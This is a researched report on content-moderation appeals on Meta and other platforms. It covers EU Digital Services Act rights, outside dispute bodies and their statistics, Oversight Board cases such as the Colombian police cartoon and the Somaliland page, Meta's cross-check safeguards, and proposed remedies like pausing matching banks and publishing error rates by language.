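Suppose Facebook removes a Portuguese baker's Christmas greeting as spam. Article 17 of the Act requires Facebook to tell her which rule it applied, which facts it relied on, whether it used software and how she can challenge the decision. Outside the EU, users depend more on the company's own practice. The Oversight Board asked Meta to notify Instagram users when it covers their posts with a warning screen. In its report on the second half of 2025, Meta marked the request as complete but acknowledged that it doesn't explicitly notify them.

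Over a year, Meta's notification rates for posts it removed after formal government reports rose by 9 per cent on Facebook and 16 per cent on Instagram, according to Turner (2026) in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*. The rate is close to 100 per cent for posts that Meta restricts under local law. A notice can still give the wrong reason, as it did for viewers of Narendra Modi's blocked video.

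Many people don't appeal after they receive the notice. EU users have appealed 165 million decisions since the Act began to apply, and platforms have reversed almost 50 million of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). But Trujillo and colleagues counted 630 million decisions on social platforms in the second half of 2025 alone. At that pace, users would have appealed only about one decision in fifteen over two years. This estimate is crude because the two counts don't cover exactly the same platforms. Many who didn't appeal were presumably spammers who knew why their posts were removed. Others, like the baker, may have decided that one greeting wasn't worth the trouble.

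Meta puts appeals in a queue and ranks them much as it ranks newly flagged posts, by severity, spread and likelihood of a violation, according to the Oversight Board's *Reporting on Somaliland Current Affairs* (2025). This helps reviewers find dangerous posts, but a greeting with forty views scores low on all three criteria. The more obviously harmless a post looks, the longer its appeal is likely to wait, and Meta automatically closes some appeals that no one has reviewed. In a 2021 case, the Board asked Meta to prioritize appeals that rely on an exception to a rule. Meta is still assessing whether it can.

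A language model may well read the appeal, since models now handle about half of the requests Meta used to send to people. Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act limits this. Platforms must let users complain free of charge for at least six months after a decision, and must not settle complaints solely by automated means. Qualified staff must supervise the process, but the Act doesn't specify how long a person must spend on each complaint. A reviewer who approves a model's verdicts in bulk might meet the Act's wording while catching few mistakes. Platforms that breach the Act risk fines of up to 6 per cent of global revenue, according to the law firm RPC's *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026).

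Users can also help the second reviewer by explaining what they meant. At the Oversight Board's urging, Meta added features that let people give context, for example that a post is satire or condemns the hatred it quotes. Such an explanation could help get a Diwali joke about firecrackers restored. It is less useful for spam removals, which often depend on how many times someone posted the same thing.

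### Outside dispute bodies in the EU

After Facebook rejects the baker's appeal, she can go to a certified dispute body under Article 21. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that nine such bodies operate in eight member states. The platform pays for the procedure, and the user usually pays nothing. The platform must engage with the body's decision in good faith but isn't bound by it.

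The figures below come from Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) and cover April 2025 to March 2026. The Centre handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, Pinterest and YouTube.

| What the user disputed | Eligible disputes | Decisions after seeing the content | Platform overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal of the user's post | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
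| Platform's refusal to remove someone else's post | Nearly 5,000 | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| Suspension of the user's account | More than 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

The Centre received more than 24,000 disputes in all. If EU users lost about 58 million appeals a year, the average implied by the Commission's totals, that is one dispute for every 2,400 failed appeals. The Centre complains that platforms don't tell users clearly enough about their right to an outside decision. The baker would also face a language barrier, because the Centre's form is available in seven languages but not in Portuguese. Spam isn't among the policy areas for which the Centre published results on removed posts.

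In 72 per cent of its decisions, the Centre ruled for the user by default because the platform didn't supply the disputed content. Counting these default decisions, users won about 88 per cent of the time, but in most of those wins the Centre couldn't judge whether the platform had made a mistake. Content was missing most often in disputes over suspended accounts. Meta supplied it in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes over Facebook and Instagram suspensions, so a campaign that lost its account would probably get a default decision.

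Winning an appeal to an outside dispute body doesn't guarantee that the platform will restore the post. User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, checks whether platforms end up treating content as it recommended. According to Eder and colleagues, they did in close to 90 per cent of TikTok cases and about 13 per cent of Meta cases. Users got what they had asked for in 69 per cent of TikTok cases and under 7 per cent of Meta cases. Some of the researchers work for User Rights, which has an interest in platforms obeying its decisions, but Appeals Centre Europe reports similar problems. Outside bodies overturned platforms' decisions in 52 per cent of closed cases in early 2025, which the European Commission describes as "restoring content and accounts", but that description is too generous for Meta's users.

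Even a successful case takes a long time. The Centre took 65 days on average to reach a decision, so if the baker filed her dispute on 2 January, she could expect an answer around 8 March. A Czech photographer who disputed the removal of a picture in December 2025 got it back in March 2026. That delay may be acceptable for a work of art, but a Christmas greeting restored in March reaches almost nobody who would want it. Facebook restored the Nabi Day greeting in Keralam more than a week after the feast.

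Restoring a post late still does some good if the platform also cancels the strike, which could otherwise count against the baker later. When the Centre found that TikTok had wrongly suspended a Romanian user, it recommended that TikTok restore the post and withdraw the strike, and TikTok reported that it had done so.

### Why the overturn rate is not the error rate

The overturn rate is the share of appealed decisions that a platform or outside body reverses. It tends to be higher than the error rate because people whose harmless posts are removed are more likely to appeal. It also depends on how accurately the second reviewer judges the post.

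Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, 900 of them wrongly. One in five people whose posts were wrongly removed appeals, compared with one in twenty of the others. The table compares a careful second review with one that repeats half of the original mistakes. In both cases, the reviewers also restore 2 per cent of the appealed posts that did break a rule.

| | Careful second review | Second review repeats half the mistakes |
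|---|---|---|
| Appeals over harmless posts | 180 | 180 |
| Appeals over violating posts | 455 | 455 |
| Harmless posts restored | 144 | 90 |
| Violating posts restored | 9 | 9 |
| Overturn rate | 24% | 16% |
| Harmless posts still missing | 756 | 810 |

The error rate is 9 per cent in both columns, but the overturn rate falls when the second review gets worse. A company could therefore weaken its appeals and then cite the lower overturn rate as proof that its first decisions had improved. This is a danger if similar models make both decisions, because their errors overlap.

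Selective appeals also inflate Appeals Centre Europe's 52 per cent, probably more strongly. Few people appeal a removal to the platform and then to an outside body unless they feel sure they are right. The figure is good evidence that platforms' internal appeals miss many mistakes, but not that half of all removals are wrong.

A high overturn rate for copies of a single image is much more informative, because reviewers are judging the same content each time. If they keep restoring the same greeting card, the card is almost certainly harmless. A low overturn rate is weaker evidence that removals were right, since it can also result from tired or careless reviewing. The Oversight Board has ruled on a case of each kind.

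### The Colombian police cartoon

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia commented with a cartoon parodying the national police crest. It showed three officers kicking and beating a figure on the ground, and its caption ended "Bolillo y Pata", or "baton and kick". The comment had three views and no user reports when Meta removed it in January 2022, according to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022).

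The cartoon was removed because it had been mistakenly added to a media matching bank for criminal organisations. Meta can set a bank to check only new uploads or to scan older posts too, so a picture can be removed long after it was posted. Two reviewers normally have to agree before an image enters this type of bank, so either both misjudged the cartoon or the safeguard failed.

The user appealed and lost. Meta decided that the cartoon didn't break its rule on dangerous organisations after all but did break its rule on violence and incitement. The company later accepted that both the removal and the appeal decision were wrong. Of the 215 people who appealed over the cartoon, the user was apparently one of only five who lost.

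Each successful appeal restored one copy but left the cartoon in the bank, so the software kept removing others. Around the time Meta removed the user's comment, its monitoring system alerted engineers to the number of removals and successful appeals. The cartoon was still in the bank a month later, when the Board asked about the case. Meta then restored the comment and the remaining copies and cancelled the related strikes.

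Meta didn't let the Board publish the total number of removals, saying it would not accurately reflect the quality of the matching system. The Board said only that the number was significant even for a company of Meta's size. Without the total, outsiders can't tell what share of the removals the 215 appeals represent.

### Cross-check and other safeguards

Meta also tries to prevent or correct mistakes without waiting for an appeal. Its best-known safeguard, cross-check, has two parts. In the first, Sensitive Entity Secondary Review, staff put accounts on a list, and posts from those accounts get an extra review. The list can include elected officials, government bodies, human rights organisations, media outlets, businesses, advertisers, creators and accounts that Meta has wrongly penalised before. A large following makes an account more likely to be listed.

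General Secondary Review, the other part, can cover anyone's post. Software ranks decisions by the risk of a mistake, the sensitivity of the topic and account, and the severity of the penalty. An ordinary greeting is eligible in principle, but it is ranked against posts from far more prominent accounts.

Meta's Dynamic Multi Review sends a post that someone has already judged to more reviewers until a majority agree. Meta turns it on for particular queues, depending on how severe the violation is and how many reviewers are available.

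High-Impact False Positive Override (HIPO) looks for removals that were probably mistakes and ranks them for another review, so a post can be restored even if its owner never appealed. Like appeals, it depends on reviewers having time to clear a queue. In 2022 the Oversight Board described how an Indian newspaper's Urdu report on the Taliban had entered the HIPO queue but had gone unreviewed for lack of Urdu-speaking staff.

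These systems mostly protect people whose posts would be costly or embarrassing for Meta to remove by mistake, as well as some whose speech matters to the public. An official page such as the Keralam chief minister's would fit the government category, though Meta has not said whether the page was on the list. The Board has asked Meta to separate accounts it protects on human rights grounds from those it protects for business reasons. Meta has not yet decided whether to do so.

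In March 2026 Meta described plans to identify accounts at risk of wrong enforcement "during high-risk or politically sensitive events". Seven months later it suspended No Kings during a national protest.

### The Somaliland page

The Board's October 2025 case involved no classifier. A freelance journalist ran a Facebook page with about 90,000 followers in Somaliland, which declared independence from Somalia in 1991 without winning international recognition. In January 2025 the page published four posts in Somali. Two showed President Abdirahman Mohamed Abdullahi on foreign trips, with captions saying the authorities had banned media coverage. The other two were about an official ceremony and a political conference.

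Two users reported the page under the rules on dangerous organisations and hateful conduct, but neither reported the individual posts. A single human reviewer decided that the page was hateful, took it down, removed all four posts and added a strike to the journalist's account. None of this followed Meta's own rules. Removing four posts at once should have added only one strike to the page, which was not enough to take it down, and the page's name, description and pictures broke no rules.

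The journalist appealed all five decisions. Meta's system gave each post two further reviews by a group of six moderators, one of whom had made the original decision. All eight reviews reached the same result. The system automatically closed the appeal over the page without anyone looking at it.

Meta reversed all its decisions once the Board took the case. It blamed the eight failed reviews on moderators' "lack of concentration due to fatigue" and on a software fault that recorded decisions automatically when a moderator stepped away from an open case. Some of the eight reviews may therefore not have involved a person. Meta couldn't explain the original decisions, partly because its tools don't record reviewers' reasoning in much detail.

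Meta used Dynamic Multi Review for the appeals over the posts but not for the page. The page wasn't on the cross-check list, and the decisions weren't selected for General Secondary Review. Meta's programme for registered journalists, which can help an account get onto the list, doesn't operate in Somalia and excludes freelancers. When the Oversight Board asked which East African journalists and media outlets had cross-check protection, Meta declined to give an overview.

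Every decision in this case was wrong, and none was overturned before the Board stepped in. The Board also found ten other appeals from Somaliland in which Meta then admitted a mistake. These appeals can't establish an error rate for Somali, since the Board sees only what users send it, but they make it unlikely that a single tired reviewer caused the whole problem.

The case also shows that human review does not always prevent wrong removals, since two reports and one careless reviewer were enough to cause this one. Authorities in Somaliland put heavy pressure on journalists, and the Board considers malicious reports by people linked to the state a significant risk there, but no public evidence shows who reported this page.

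### What Meta has done about the Board's recommendations

The Board's decisions on individual posts bind Meta, but its recommendations don't. By the end of 2025 Meta had responded to 326 recommendations and had committed to carrying out 80 per cent of them, or to exploring whether it could. That figure is hard to interpret because it combines the two kinds of commitment. In its report on the second half of 2025, Meta marked seven recommendations on enforcement as complete, but it had carried out only one in full. It had carried out the other six "in part", including the unfulfilled request for notices about warning screens.

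After the cartoon case, the Board asked Meta to recheck banked images that attract many successful appeals, set a time limit for removing wrong entries, and publish error rates for its banks by policy. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon Depicting*, last updated in June 2023, describes an "appeals circuit breaker" that some teams had begun to use. If a few appeals over an image succeed, and they make up a reasonable share of the total, the system stops acting on the image until someone reviews it again. Staff can then move a harmless image to a bank of images for the software to ignore, which protects later copies.

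By late 2025 Meta had added a pause for banked images that suddenly match a large number of posts. The system stops enforcing the entry while staff review it, and if they miss their deadline, the pause becomes permanent. This would probably have kept most copies of the cartoon up, and it should protect a popular festival picture even better, since thousands of people post the same one on the same day. The deadline is confidential. A picture that circulates in one small town may never reach the volume that triggers a pause.

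Meta refused to publish error rates for its matching banks. It argued that separate figures would confuse people because later parts of its system can correct a bank's errors. The cartoon case weakens this argument, since those later parts included the appeals and the alert, which did not correct the bank's error.

The Board has since asked for a similar alarm for symbols on Meta's list of dangerous organisations. This could also matter for holiday posts, because many Hindus draw a swastika at Diwali as a sign of good fortune, and software that looks for Nazi symbols could mistake it for one. Meta is still assessing the request.

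In the Somaliland case, the Board recommended that nobody review appeals against their own decisions. It also called for closer checks before Meta takes down a page, one clear public guide to the rules for pages, and cross-check protection for journalists in repressive places, with follower requirements scaled to the size of the country. Meta's enforcement updates for the second half of 2025 don't mention the case, but the company told the Board that it had coached the reviewers and planned more training.

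In its first ruling on disabled accounts, in June 2026, the Board called for a fair appeals process and clear information for users, according to MLex's *Meta’s account bans raise human-rights concerns, its Oversight Board says* (2026). The ruling concerned permanent bans for targeting public figures, not the temporary suspensions that affected campaigns in the autumn. Meta has funded the Board through 2028, according to Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026), so the Board should have time to return to the subject.

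### Proposed remedies and their drawbacks

One proposal is for someone independent of the platform to review any automated decision against a public official before it takes effect. This would have prevented the removal of the Nabi Day greeting if software was responsible. It would also make covert political favouritism harder, because an outsider would see each decision.

Officials already have the easiest access to a remedy, which is an argument against an official list. The Keralam chief minister's office got its posts back within hours by writing two letters, while a Keralam resident whose identical greeting was removed would have had to start with an appeal form. Officials' posts can also do more harm than other people's, and a delay in removing a minister's call to violence could lead to deaths. An official list would protect whoever is in power, so in Somaliland it would cover the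 president's page but not a journalist reporting on the president.

It would be fairer to base the extra check on the rule and the penalty than on who posted. Platforms could leave suspected spam up, perhaps with reduced reach, until a second review. They could also require a person's approval before suspending any established account, except in an emergency such as a hacking attack. More spam would stay visible for longer, and reviewers would have more work. Still, this is easier to defend than a privilege for officials or for presidential campaigns, such as Meta's promise of two-hour reviews in Brazil.

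Platforms could also test their systems on genuine holiday posts before each festival and each software update. A few hundred posts would usually be enough to catch a serious fault. If an update makes a system remove 1 per cent of Onam greetings, a test on 300 of them has about a 5 per cent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of missing the fault. A test that small couldn't measure an error rate of 1 in 10,000, but sudden faults do the most damage and are the easiest to fix.

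Such a test gives little information about errors from spam limits or from a picture that a reviewer adds to a matching bank the next morning. Engineers may also tune a system to pass the test without improving how it handles greetings in general. Whoever chooses the festivals would probably think of Christmas and Diwali long before a harvest feast celebrated by speakers of a small language. Using new greetings each year and asking local staff for advice would reduce these problems at little cost.

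Of the four proposals, correcting every removal caused by a wrong matching entry seems to offer the most benefit for the effort. One decision can restore thousands of posts, including those of people who never appealed, and cancel the resulting strikes. Meta did this for the cartoon, but only after the Board chose the case. Platforms should do it automatically and notify each user, because some may no longer want an old post to reappear.

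It is hard to decide when to stop automatically removing posts that match an entry. A video of a massacre can also match a large number of posts in an hour, and pausing removals would then help it spread at the worst moment. People who want it to stay up could flood the platform with appeals to trigger a pause. Counting only successful appeals makes the system harder to exploit, and platforms could exclude child abuse and terrorist material from automatic pauses. For everything else, a short pause usually does less harm than repeating a mistake thousands of times.

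The last proposal is for platforms to publish their error rates by language. This would test the complaint by Meta employees that the company's systems are weakest outside English, and show governments and users where to press for improvement. The Meta report describes an early version of a new system for measuring precision and reviewers' performance. Meta has promised to share data from this system with the Board as the system matures, which is less than the public comparison between languages that the Board requested.

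Meta's worry about confusion has some merit. One language may have a higher error rate because it has more political argument or less obvious spam, not because the software handles it badly. Spammers could also use the figures to find languages in which a platform removes little. The work involved isn't a strong objection. A random sample of 400 removals per language would be enough to estimate an error rate of around 10 per cent to within about three percentage points. If two people judged each post, 50 languages would take 40,000 judgements, or about 670 hours at a minute each.

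Finding enough independent judges would be harder in the smaller languages. If the auditors for Somali came from the same team as the six moderators in the Somaliland case, they might miss the same mistakes. A platform could have outside speakers of the language check part of each sample and publish how often they disagreed with the auditors.
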